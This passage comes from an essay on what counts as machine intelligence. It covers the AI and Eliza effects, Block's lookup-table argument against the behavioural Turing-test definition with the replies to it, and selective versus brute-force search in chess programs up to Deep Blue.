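The ratings from 2020 give some support to the idea that people are less likely to call a program AI when they know how it works. The IT professionals, who presumably knew more about how the examples worked, rated them less typical of AI overall than the other participants did (an average of 4.58 against 4.95). Car navigation, which finds routes by a well-known kind of search, scored 3.75 among the professionals and 4.93 among the others. But the professionals ranked neural networks third, so understanding a method doesn't seem to be enough to make them withdraw the label. Among the other participants, those who felt more familiar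 with the examples rated them more typical (a correlation of 0.35), so familiarity alone doesn't seem to make people withdraw it either. These ratings concern only the label "AI", which people could keep using for a chess program they no longer find intelligent.

The best evidence that people do move their standards comes from a study of what they consider essential to being human. *The AI Effect*, a 2023 paper by the psychologists Santoro and Monin, uses that term in a slightly different sense. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they divided about 800 people into two groups. One read an article about an AI revolution, and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential 20 traits are to being human. The people who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that machines seem to lack, such as personality, morality and relationships.

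A reader may have taken "essential to being human" to mean "what sets humans apart", which would make it reasonable to give more weight to traits that machines don't share. Otherwise, the change looks like moving the goalposts, because reading about a machine can't change what people are. The experiment also didn't ask about intelligence, so people could come to value morality more as a human trait while thinking just as highly of a machine's reasoning.

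Standards for calling a machine intelligent can also fall, though people who complain about moving goalposts usually assume that only sceptics move them. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) argues that researchers once judged translation systems by how far they were from 100% accuracy, partly because a mistake could cause a political crisis. Later systems had commercial uses that required far less accuracy, and people announced that AI had arrived.

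### The Eliza effect

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and credit a very simple program with understanding. This is called the Eliza effect, after a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched the user's typed sentence for keywords and fitted part of it into a prepared reply. A mention of the user's mother, for instance, could prompt a request to hear more about the family. ELIZA was closer to a lookup table than to a search, but it needed far fewer entries than a full table would because each pattern covered many sentences.

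The same kind of person could dismiss a chess computer and confide in ELIZA, perhaps because the everyday concept of intelligence includes conversing well and taking an interest in others, as well as solving problems. A chess program resembles the ideal intelligent person only in solving problems, while ELIZA seems to do the other two. This explanation fits Neisser's idea that people judge intelligence by overall resemblance to such an ideal, but it is a guess, because the surveys behind that idea asked about people, not machines.

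Not knowing how a machine works may also contribute. According to *Seeing Minds in Others*, people who have no better explanation, for example because they know little about computers, tend to explain a machine's behaviour by its intentions. Both effects might then arise because people imagine a mind behind a method they can't see and stop when they learn what the method is. Turing seems to have expected something similar. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* connects this with his decision to have average people judge whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation, rather than experts on machines, who might explain the intelligence away.

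Knowing about a machine's mechanism needn't change how people respond to it. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses the Garland test, named after the writer of the film *Ex Machina*, which a machine passes if somebody attributes consciousness to it while knowing that it is artificial. The article argues that current systems already pass with a significant proportion of users, and compares this to placebos that work even on patients who know what they are taking. However, a user could attribute consciousness to a machine without attributing intelligence to it, or the reverse, so passing the test doesn't show that users consider the machine intelligent.

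How others present a machine also matters. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), US adults without specialist knowledge of computing watched videos about language models. Describing the models as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them.

Hawley describes both reactions in himself. As an astrophysicist he had written many programs that solve equations by gradually improving an answer, and he never thought of them as learning. Then he watched a small neural network make repeated mistakes before it learned to add binary numbers, and he felt that he had created a tiny agent. He later rebuilt the network's calculations in a spreadsheet, where he could see every step. His enthusiasm faded somewhat, mostly because the work was tedious, but he felt it again when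 he showed the program to students two years later. However, the spreadsheet contained a procedure for working out the sums, and he might have felt differently if it had held only a list of every sum with its answer.

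## Could a machine that looks up every answer be intelligent?

A spreadsheet that listed every sum with its answer would give correct results without doing any adding. In 1956 Claude Shannon and the AI pioneer John McCarthy remarked that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but wouldn't fit our usual concept of it (quoted in Shieber 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). Block developed this idea into a detailed argument in 1981, describing a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist McDermott (2013) observes that almost everyone who hears the argument agrees with it, but he tries to refute it.

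### The definition that Block attacks

In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Turing suggested asking whether a machine could pass instead of whether it can think. He considered passing sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since a machine might think very differently from a person. Others turned his suggestion into a behavioural definition, on which being intelligent just means being able to pass.

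Block improves this definition before attacking it, so that his argument doesn't depend on careless wording. If "intelligent" meant "passes the test", it would make no sense to ask whether a machine had passed by luck or failed because of a faulty keyboard. The result would also depend on the judge, who might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or be fooled by a program like ELIZA. Block therefore removes the judge and asks only whether the machine's replies are sensible.

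He grants his opponents, for the sake of argument, that "sensible" can be defined without mentioning intelligence. In another text, a reading for edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, he objects that giving sensible answers is itself a mental notion. Even ordinary descriptions of behaviour often presuppose a mental cause. For example, the same movements could be a throw or a dance to get rid of ants.

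Block also changes the definition so that it depends on what a system has the capacity to do, rather than what it tends to do. A paralysed person can't answer questions, and a clever person pretending to be stupid won't answer them well, but both have the capacity to do so. This change protects the definition from the usual objections to behaviourism, the view that mental states are just tendencies to behave in certain ways. Critics point out that a good enough actor could hide a real pain or fake one. It is harder to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly, in every possible conversation, without being intelligent.

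In the final version of the definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks nobody actually makes.

### Every conversation on a tape

English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so many of them in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long typed conversations. Block imagines a very large team that goes through them all and records on tape those in which one party always responds sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might write them as a particular character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

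When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this for an hour. In McDermott's example, the judge mentions the sunshine, the machine replies that the forecast was for rain, and the judge admits to having lied. The machine then looks up this opening and finds the reply "I guess I pass the first part of the test!"

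A second version of the machine saves space by storing a tree, much like the one for noughts and crosses. The tree has a branch for everything the judge might type but only one reply to each. McDermott adds that the machine must store pauses as well as words. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if both answers came equally fast.

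Block's argument then runs as follows:

1. According to the behavioural definition, anything that has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity, provided that the programmers have done their job properly.
3. Such a machine is possible, at least in the sense that its description contains no contradiction.
4. The machine is not intelligent.
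5. Therefore the behavioural definition is false.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Block writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers. If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

Block concedes that he hasn't quite described a machine that behaves exactly like a particular intelligent person, because a team that writes sensible replies for Aunt Bertha might not write the ones she would actually give. He suggests that the team could work out her exact replies from a psychological or physiological theory of her.

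The argument also extends beyond typed conversation. Block imagines an intelligent being whose eyes work like film cameras and send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures of a given size is finite, so the number of possible sequences of them in a given time is finite too. In principle, programmers could list every sequence and store a movement for each one, creating a robot that acts sensibly in every situation by looking up everything it does.

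### Whose intelligence is it?

Block argues that his reasoning still allows a machine designed by people to have intelligence of its own, depending on what the designers put in. If they build in general ways of learning and solving problems, the machine can produce answers that they never thought of, and the intelligence belongs to the machine. He compares the designers to parents, whose efforts may have produced a child's intelligence without making it theirs. But if the conversation machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of that pun in that context.

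Block also compares the machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies when a sensible person is at the other end. Both devices pass on someone else's intelligence. But the person on the radio has to hear the question, whereas the machine's programmers finish their work before the judge types anything. This is why the machine, unlike the radio, has the capacity that the behavioural definition requires.

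Other critics accuse Block of changing the subject, because if people judge intelligence by behaviour, adding a condition about internal processes seems to give the word a new meaning. Block answers with the story of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius until we learn his method, which he got from a comic book. Jones plays second against one grandmaster and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's move onto the other board, waits for the second grandmaster's reply, and copies that back. In effect the grandmasters are playing each other, so Jones will either draw both games or win one and lose the other.

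When we learn what Jones is doing, we stop admiring his chess without changing what we mean by "intelligent". Our ordinary concept already allows that a performance can mislead us about the performer. Block also draws on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's account of words for natural kinds, such as "gold". A piece of metal can pass all the everyday tests for gold yet be something else, and a chemist who says so isn't redefining the word.

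The Jones example helps to show that good behaviour can be poor evidence of intelligence, but it is not enough to support Block's verdict that the machine has no thought or reason at all. Jones reads comics, understands a plan and carries it out, so he certainly has thoughts. We learn only that he may not be good at chess. Block distinguishes how intelligent someone is from whether they can think or reason at all, and the example concerns only the first.

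In a footnote, Block asks us to imagine that the same machine came into existence by a cosmic accident. Nobody wrote its replies, so it isn't repeating anyone. He considers it just as unintelligent as the original, because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". So although the programmers explain why the original machine seems intelligent, it is unintelligent because its processing is so simple.

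### Martians and simple machines

People often suspect that making intelligence depend on internal processes is a prejudice in favour of minds like ours. Block tries to remove this suspicion by imagining Martians who behave just like humans. We trade with them, enjoy their films and read their papers in our journals. Then psychologists from both planets discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. The two kinds of mind might differ like two engineering designs, one that draws conclusions directly from English sentences and another that first translates them into a logical language that makes the conclusions easier to draw. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to decide that the Martians had never been intelligent.

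Block's own condition doesn't exclude them. It rules out only behaviour that comes from a certain kind of process, and many other kinds may be good enough. An opponent could still object that the machine's way of processing information deserves to be called intelligence as much as ours does, or that perhaps we have intelligence, it has "shmintelligence", and neither is better. Block replies that he objects to the machine's lack of "richness", not to its being different from us. He suggests that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, but admits that he can't say much more.

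Block doesn't think he needs a better definition of intelligence to reject the behavioural one. If somebody proposed a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive, we could reject it without having a better one. This is a fair reply to someone who defends the behavioural definition, but it limits what we can conclude about other machines. A program that plays out every line of noughts and crosses calculates its moves by a general procedure, so it isn't merely passing on its programmer's choices, but the procedure is very simple. Without a clearer account of what counts as rich processing, we can't tell from Block's argument whether such a program is intelligent.

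Someone might ask Block what he would say if human brains turned out to work like his machine. He compares this to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can agree that God would then exist and remain an atheist. Block would likewise consider calling the machine intelligent if people worked that way, but he sees overwhelming evidence that people don't speak by looking up remarks that someone stored in their brains in advance.

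### Too many conversations

The machine could never exist in practice, because of the combinatorial explosion. Block's rough calculation starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The machine would then have to store (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

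McDermott calculates the number more carefully and finds it much larger. He lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, and estimates about 10^367 possible inputs at each turn. For a conversation with 50 exchanges, he estimates that the tree would have about 10^17,500 entries. His figures give (10^367)^50 = 10^18,350, but either tree would be too large to fit in the universe.

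Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The behavioural definition is meant to define what intelligence is, so it has to hold in imaginary cases too. If someone defined a bachelor as a man who lives alone, we could refute him by imagining a bachelor who shares a flat, even if every actual bachelor happened to live alone. Block adds that the machine might even be physically possible in a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible, because a small space there could store unlimited information.

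He also suggests ways of making the machine smaller. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. The machine could also be allowed some human weaknesses, since many people taking a long test would get bored, lose the thread or ramble. A machine that combined a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's might then do as well as most people.

McDermott objects that these shortcuts change the example. Suppose the judge gives a name early on and later asks the machine to repeat it. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might give. A programmer could save an enormous amount of space by having the machine store the name and insert it later, but the machine would then be keeping track of something it had been told. McDermott writes that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". If enough tricks of this kind produced a machine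 that could talk like a person for an hour, it would no longer be obvious that the machine was stupid. This makes it much harder for Block to claim both that the machine is trivially simple and that it could be built.

### A test without a fixed end

Block's machine also has to be built for a test of known length. If it has only an hour of recorded conversation, it can't reply in the sixty-first minute, so a judge could catch it by stopping the test at a random time. Block points out that programmers could prepare a long enough tape for any time limit, and that people have limits too. Few people could keep talking for ninety years, and nobody could for five hundred.

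An opponent might reply that people stop only because they get tired, go mad or die, and that without such interruptions they, unlike the machine, could converse for ever. Block accepts that this may be true. But to explain which interruptions to ignore, the opponent has to separate the mechanisms that handle language from memory, motivation and emotion. She then concedes Block's point, because she is distinguishing people from the machine by how their minds work.

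This reply works against a strict behaviourist. But someone willing to discuss mechanisms can agree with Block and still observe that a person, unlike a table, doesn't need a separate stored reply for every turn a conversation might take.

### Is something wrong with the machine's behaviour?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He therefore takes the example to support a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

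This may seem puzzling, since Block designed the machine to say everything an intelligent speaker would. Ben-Yami compares the machine to a man who woos someone with romantic poetry that another man is whispering to him. The suitor makes the same sounds a poet would, but if we describe him as reciting and the poet as composing, then the two behave differently. The machine similarly gives only the answers its programmers have supplied, so we might deny that it is answering questions in the full sense.

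Part of this disagreement is about what counts as behaviour. Block means the judge's remarks and the machine's replies, including the replies it would give if the judge typed something else. By that standard, the machine's behaviour is faultless. Ben-Yami's comparison works only if behaviour also includes where the words came from, which a judge couldn't discover from the conversation alone. Someone who accepts this broader meaning can still call herself a behaviourist, but she can no longer claim that a record of every possible conversation would settle whether a machine is intelligent.

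The machine that came about by accident creates a further difficulty, because it has no programmers who could have supplied its answers. Someone who thinks it is still unintelligent needs another reason, and Block's is that its processing is too simple. Someone who calls a machine unintelligent because its answers came from its programmers may have to treat the accidental machine differently from an identical one that a team wrote.

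### What building the table would take

McDermott asks where the table would come from. Suppose an actor secretly takes the test for the machine, pretending to be Aunt Bertha. That is cheating, since the judge is talking to a person. Now suppose that 10^367 tiny actors each record a reply to one possible remark just before the judge makes it, and the machine plays back the right recording. The judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. Next, the actors prepare two remarks ahead, which takes about (10^367)^2 = 10^734 of them, then three remarks ahead, and so on until they have recorded replies for the whole hour in advance.

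McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he concludes that a table written by thinking beings is a recording of their minds and not a proper candidate for the test. Block would agree that the intelligence belongs to the writers, but he still considers the machine a candidate because the writers never hear the questions. McDermott thinks this makes no difference, since it only lengthens the delay.

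He then describes how a table could arise without any actors. He assumes that a computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind is possible and that it would have her beliefs and desires, leaving aside whether it would have conscious experiences. He assumes this to be fair to both sides, because if no program could have a mind, nobody would need a giant table to show that the test is unreliable.

An optimising compiler is a tool that automatically rewrites a program so that it runs faster without changing what it does. McDermott imagines a compiler with unlimited time and space rewriting the model of Aunt Bertha. For each remark the judge might open with, it works out the model's reply and what the model would then know, and writes both into the program. It does the same for every possible second remark, then every third, until it has covered the full hour of conversation and turned the model into Block's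 table. The original model might store the fact that Bertha's husband is named Herb and consult it when the judge asks. The finished program no longer contains that fact as a separate item, but the name "Herb" appears in every stored reply that needs it.

No step in this process changes what the program would say. McDermott finds no plausible step at which the program stops being intelligent, so he concludes that if the original model has mental states, the table has them too. He thinks people underestimate the table because they imagine a little clerk looking things up. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, for instance, compare it to a person who can find a square root only by consulting a list, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott replies that the clerk is only one part of the machine. A computer's processor also performs only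 simple steps, and nobody judges a whole program by what its processor understands.

The point about the clerk seems right, but the argument from small steps is weaker. A gradual change may make a difference by the end, even though we can't always say where. A similar argument works in the opposite direction. A machine with one stored greeting isn't intelligent, and adding one more stored reply never seems to make it so. If we can rely on small steps, then no table is intelligent, however large.

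To find the model's reply to a remark, the compiler has to do the same calculations the model would have done in the conversation. If those calculations amount to thinking when the judge is present, they presumably also do when the compiler performs them beforehand, although McDermott calls the rewriting mindless. The compiler would then be running the model through every possible hour of conversation and recording its replies, so by McDermott's own argument about the actors, the finished table would be a delayed recording of a mind.

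Block could also question whether McDermott's model has a mind to pass on to the table. In 1981 he imagined a robot controlled by a computer that works out what you would say from a description of your psychology, and he doubted that the robot would have any thoughts. But according to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that this claim went too far. It is much more controversial than his verdict on the table, because the robot's processing could be as complicated as ours.

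### What a long conversation can establish

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle: a machine could conceivably pass the test without being intelligent. But he thinks that if a real machine passed a full test, denying its intelligence would be mere stubbornness. He illustrates the disagreement by saying that some philosophers think of intelligence as like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a child can fake all the symptoms without having one. Others think of it as like fluency in Italian, because someone who speaks perfect Italian for an hour can't just be pretending to be fluent.

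To defend the test, Shieber has to show that a machine that passes has a general capacity to respond sensibly, and didn't just get lucky like a monkey that happens to type good answers. He also has to show that the machine hasn't memorised everything, which he expresses as a condition that its storage doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. This condition is about how the machine works, as Block insists when he answers a related proposal that intelligence must avoid an explosion of search. Shieber claims that a judge can check the condition from outside.

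He uses statistics to address luck. Suppose you throw darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three out of four land on red, you learn little about the board, but if 750 out of 1,000 do, most of it is almost certainly red. Similarly, if a machine can cope with no more than half of all possible inputs, the chance that it copes with more than three quarters of k randomly chosen inputs is less than e^(−k/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Real judges don't choose their questions at random, so these exact odds don't apply to them, but repeated testing still makes luck a poor explanation.

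Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, uses physics to calculate the longest conversation for which a machine could memorise every possibility. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, which makes about 16.7 bits a second. So t seconds of speech could go in about 2^(16.7t) different ways, and each extra second multiplies the number by roughly 100,000. He then assumes an extremely generous memory, with one bit in every Planck volume, a region about 10^−35 metres across.

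| Size of the machine | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring the time needed to fetch an answer | 36.6 seconds |
| As large as possible if a signal must reach the edge and return during the test | 26.9 seconds |
| The size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

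Because the growth is exponential, changing the assumptions makes little difference. A universe ten times as old, and therefore ten times as wide in Shieber's calculation, would add only 0.6 seconds to the first figure. By the same calculation, storing an hour would take about 10^18,000 bits, which is close to McDermott's estimate even though he counted typed characters instead of speech.

These figures don't refute Block's argument about the definition, because he never claimed that anyone could build the machine, but they do change what we should infer from a conversation. If a machine talks sensibly for an hour on any subject the judge chooses, we can now rule out the possibility that it is using a complete table of answers. Before the calculation, we had no neutral way to compare that explanation with intelligence. This may be all Turing needed. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane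 Proudfoot, who argue that Turing claimed only that a machine that does well in the test actually thinks, not that such a machine would think in every imaginable world.

So the argument succeeds against anyone who holds that intelligence consists in giving the right responses. They can still insist that the table is intelligent, as Poole and Mackworth's textbook definition implies, but then they must say the same of a machine that no programmer wrote and that only matches strings of letters. Block's argument doesn't show that behaviour is bad evidence of intelligence. How good the evidence is depends on whether a table of answers would fit in the machine, which varies greatly from task to task. Lomont needed only 96 entries for perfect noughts and crosses, so a program that never loses at that game gives us almost no reason to think it does more than look up its moves. Similarly, a student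 who memorises last year's exam answers can do well if the questions stay the same, so an examiner who wants to test her understanding should change them.

Even if a complete table is ruled out, the judge might be talking to a hidden person, as in Jones's games, or to a machine that stores many answers and works out the rest, a possibility people raise about language models. Shieber says that he has answered only Block's objection and that another argument against the test might succeed.

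Brute-force search also avoids the storage limit. A program can play out every line of a game one at a time and discard each one after scoring it, so it needs very little memory. Its limit is time, as Shannon found when he estimated how long a perfect chess machine would take to choose its first move.

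## Does search become intelligent when it is selective?

Brute-force search usually runs out of time, so a program that finds good answers with far less searching can solve problems that brute force can't. Newell and Simon, whose noughts-and-crosses program follows an ordered list of rules, thought this ability was central to intelligence. Block quotes them as saying that the task of intelligence is to prevent the combinatorial explosion that always threatens a search.

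In their view, a problem consists of a test for recognising a solution and a generator that produces candidates. With a padlock, the test is whether the lock opens, and the generator is whatever decides which code to dial next. Anyone can open the lock eventually by dialling every code, but an intelligent problem solver has a better generator, which produces the right answer early.

Newell and Simon illustrate this with simple equations. To solve 5x + 4 = 2x + 19, one generator tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and finds on the sixth attempt that x = 5. It would go on forever if the answer were a fraction. Another generator subtracts 2x from both sides, subtracts 4, and divides by 3, which gives the answer without any wrong guesses. Newell and Simon would call only the second generator intelligent. It uses the rules for changing an equation without changing its solution, and it compares the current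 equation with the target form, "x = a number".

A generator can use information only if some is available. If a factory sets padlock codes at random, no order of dialling is better than any other, so nobody can choose a more intelligent order, although some people will find the code sooner by luck. Newell and Simon therefore have no reason to consider someone less intelligent for searching exhaustively for a random code. The viewers in the first mouse experiment seemed to agree, since they hardly marked down a mouse that had to look everywhere.

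It also follows that a lot of searching is no sign of intelligence. Suppose we cut two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and ask whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A machine could try every arrangement and find that none works. But the two missing squares are the same colour, which leaves 32 of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each. Somebody who notices this doesn't have to try any arrangements. Newell and Simon admit, though, that she may first have had to search for a useful way of looking at the board.

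### Pruning a tree

Alpha-beta pruning, a standard method in chess programs, can skip most of a search and still get the same result. Shannon illustrates minimax with a position in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions, with higher numbers better for White, and White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. The table below keeps those three values and uses invented scores for the other replies.

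| White plays | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | Black's third reply | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +6 | −2 | −7 |
| C | +2 | −6 | +4 | −6 |

Plain minimax scores all nine positions. A program with alpha-beta pruning reads the table from left to right and top to bottom, but leaves some of it out:

1. It scores all three replies to A. Black would choose the second, so White can be sure of +1 by playing A.
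2. It scores the first reply to B and gets −7. Black can now hold White to −7 or less, so B is worse than A wherever the other two replies lead. The program skips them.
3. It scores the first reply to C and gets +2. C might still be worth more than +1, so the program continues.
4. It scores the second reply to C and gets −6. This rules out C, and the program skips the last reply.

The program has scored six positions and still plays A, because the ones it skipped could not have changed its choice. If a skipped reply to B were good for White, Black would avoid it, and if it were terrible for White, B would be an even worse move.

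The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves and replies. If it had looked at Black's best reply to C before the other replies to C, it would have needed to examine only five positions. If it had examined B first, then C and then A, it would have needed to examine all nine, because each move would have turned out better than the one before.

The saving can be very large in bigger trees. A common estimate for chess is 35 legal moves per turn, slightly more than Shannon's 30. A search four moves ahead, two by each player, leads to 35^4 = 1,500,625 final positions. If the program always examines the best move first, alpha-beta pruning needs to evaluate only 2 × 35^2 − 1 = 2,449 of them.

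The formula counts the lines of play that the program must check to prove two things. To show that White's best plan achieves a certain score, the program must test that plan against every possible Black reply. Black has 35 choices on each of two turns, which makes 35^2 = 1,225 lines. To show that White can't do better, it must test every possible White move against Black's best defence, which makes another 1,225. The line in which both players do their best is in both groups, so we subtract one.

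Ordering the moves perfectly would require already knowing the best ones, which would make the search unnecessary. Real programs approximate this order, for example by looking at captures first, and do an amount of work between the two figures. The chess knowledge is in the ordering, since the pruning rule contains none and would work in many other games.

Suppose one program uses plain minimax and another uses alpha-beta pruning. Both look four moves ahead, score positions the same way and break ties the same way. They will make the same move in every position, so anyone who holds a behavioural definition must judge them equally intelligent. Newell and Simon can rank the alpha-beta program higher, because it may choose the same moves with about a six-hundredth of the work.

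With perfect move ordering, the second program can look eight moves ahead by scoring 2 × 35^4 − 1 = 3,001,249 positions, only about twice as many as the first program scores to look four moves ahead. Under a time limit, the second program will therefore normally play much better chess.

### Avoiding the explosion or postponing it

Newell and Simon's idea could be used to repair the behavioural definition of intelligence that Block attacked. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without searching through an exponentially growing number of possibilities. This seems to exclude Block's machine with its stored conversations. Block replies that anyone who accepts the repair concedes his main point, because the new condition is about how a machine works.

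He then argues that the condition fails anyway. If it means that an intelligent system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to do its task, his machine may qualify, since it or a smaller version of it might cope with a test of reasonable length. If it means that an intelligent system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since our minds may use methods that would explode if our tasks were longer.

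The second half of this dilemma is convincing, at least for chess. A player who considers only two moves at each turn still faces 2^20 lines, or about a million, to look 20 turns ahead. Alpha-beta pruning doesn't avoid the explosion either. Even with perfect ordering, every extra pair of turns multiplies the work by 35, compared with 1,225 without pruning. Newell and Simon themselves say that selective methods usually just postpone the explosion, except in unusually orderly problems such as the equation above.

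They would therefore choose postponement, where Block's argument is weaker. Shieber calculates that a memory as large as the universe couldn't hold a complete table for even a minute of conversation, so in our world the table doesn't postpone the explosion for long enough. A smaller machine would need ways to keep track of what the judge has said, and McDermott objects that such a machine is no longer obviously stupid.

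Block can still object that the table would count as intelligent in a universe with unlimited storage, even though it would work exactly as before. Newell and Simon set such cases aside because their account concerns systems with scarce resources. That is reasonable if they are explaining how intelligence works in actual people and computers, but not if they are defining "intelligence".

Block also describes a computer that never faces a combinatorial explosion. It starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body and calculates how they all move as light from a screen reaches your eyes. From this it works out what your fingers would type. Block assumes Newtonian physics for convenience and admits that computers may never be able to do the calculation. If one could, it would solve the same equations for each moment, so an hour would take about 60 times as much work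 as a minute. Block thinks such a machine would not be intelligent, because it would produce your philosophical remarks by calculating the paths of particles and not by doing philosophy.

He calls the machine only "arguably" unintelligent and says his case is incomplete. One could reply that if the computer reproduces everything that happens in your brain, it also reproduces your thinking. Still, the example shows a gap in the repaired definition, because a machine can avoid an explosion without using information about the problem, which Newell and Simon value. The particle computer avoids an explosion but is very wasteful, since it tracks even the atoms in your feet to work out your opinions.

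A machine can also use such information without having discovered it. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon describes a rule for perfect play. The player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under the other, and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose if the opponent plays correctly. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are written 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single 1. A player who reduces the pile of 3 to 1 makes every count even and can then force a win.

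Westinghouse exhibited a machine that played Nim in this way. It needed hardly any search, so it was almost ideal by the standard of economy. But most people would credit the intelligence to whoever found the rule. So when we compare how much machines search, we also need to know where their shortcuts came from.

### From Shannon's programs to Deep Blue

Newell and Simon expected selectivity to be essential for good chess. By the mid-1970s they thought brute force looked much less promising than it had when researchers first took up the game. Shannon had described both approaches. His brute-force program, Type A, examines every line to a fixed depth and then scores the positions it reaches. At three moves for each side, it would reach about 10^9 positions, which would take over 16 minutes at a million a second. It would also play badly, because it might stop in the middle of an exchange.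 If White's last move captures a queen, the program counts White as a queen ahead, even if Black is about to take White's queen in return.

Shannon's Type B program uses one rule to decide when a position is quiet enough to score, and another to decide which moves are worth examining. The second rule favours checks, captures and attacks, and becomes stricter further down the tree. Shannon warned that it must not reject moves that merely look bad, since leaving a piece where the opponent can take it is sometimes very strong.

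Selective search turned out to be difficult. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, programmers preferred Type B (selective) programs until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made Type A (brute-force) programs stronger. In a 1980 playoff for the computer championship, the fast-searching program Belle easily beat one of the few remaining selective programs. *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. Another program, Blitz, began by discarding some moves in every position, but the time it saved often didn't justify the risk of discarding a good one. The AI researcher Richard Sutton later used computer chess as an example in his essay "The Bitter Lesson".

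Newell and Simon seem to have been wrong about which programs would win. However, the successful Type A programs also skipped most of the tree, because they used alpha-beta pruning. They skipped only lines that they could prove irrelevant, whereas their rivals skipped lines that looked unpromising. Bad guesses about what to ignore can be worse than no guesses, but this is evidence only against poor selectivity, not against selectivity in general. According to the wiki, most of today's programs are closer to Type A but have some features of Type B.

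IBM's Deep Blue was a mixture of this kind. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in 1997 (Friedel, 2026, *Kasparov on machine intelligence*). According to *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001), Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov two. Special chess chips made Deep Blue's speed possible. With three minutes for a move, it could examine about 36 billion positions, a tiny part of the tree Shannon had described.

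The machine also needed to judge the positions where its search stopped. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that such programs add up features devised by human grandmasters, each with a carefully tuned weight. In Shannon's simple example, a queen counts as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. The program takes off half a point for each weakness such as an isolated pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. Deep Blue used a much more elaborate formula of this type.

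Deep Blue's designers had learned from an earlier machine that the deeper a program searches, the more selective it should be, so Deep Blue followed forcing lines well beyond its normal depth. It also used a database of grandmasters' openings, so it played the start of the game partly by looking up moves. Shannon had thought this was hardly "cheating", since chess masters memorise openings too.

Calling Deep Blue "just brute force" is therefore fair if it means that the machine depended on an enormous amount of computation, but wrong if it means that the machine tried everything. Without its speed, the same knowledge would not have beaten Kasparov.

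### Did Deep Blue think?

McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admits that a year before the match he told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best human players. After the match proved him wrong, he noticed many people rushing to say that Deep Blue was not actually intelligent.

*Deep Blue and human intelligence*, a message to an academic mailing list, quotes one such denial, which says that Deep Blue is less intelligent than the stupidest person because "it doesn't think, it reacts". The quoted passage also cites Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, as saying there was no psychology at work in it, and adds that it didn't learn about its opponent as it played. In a reply, an AI researcher protested that few problems had been more closely identified with AI than chess. DeRose (1997), in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, agreed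 and blamed what others call the AI effect.

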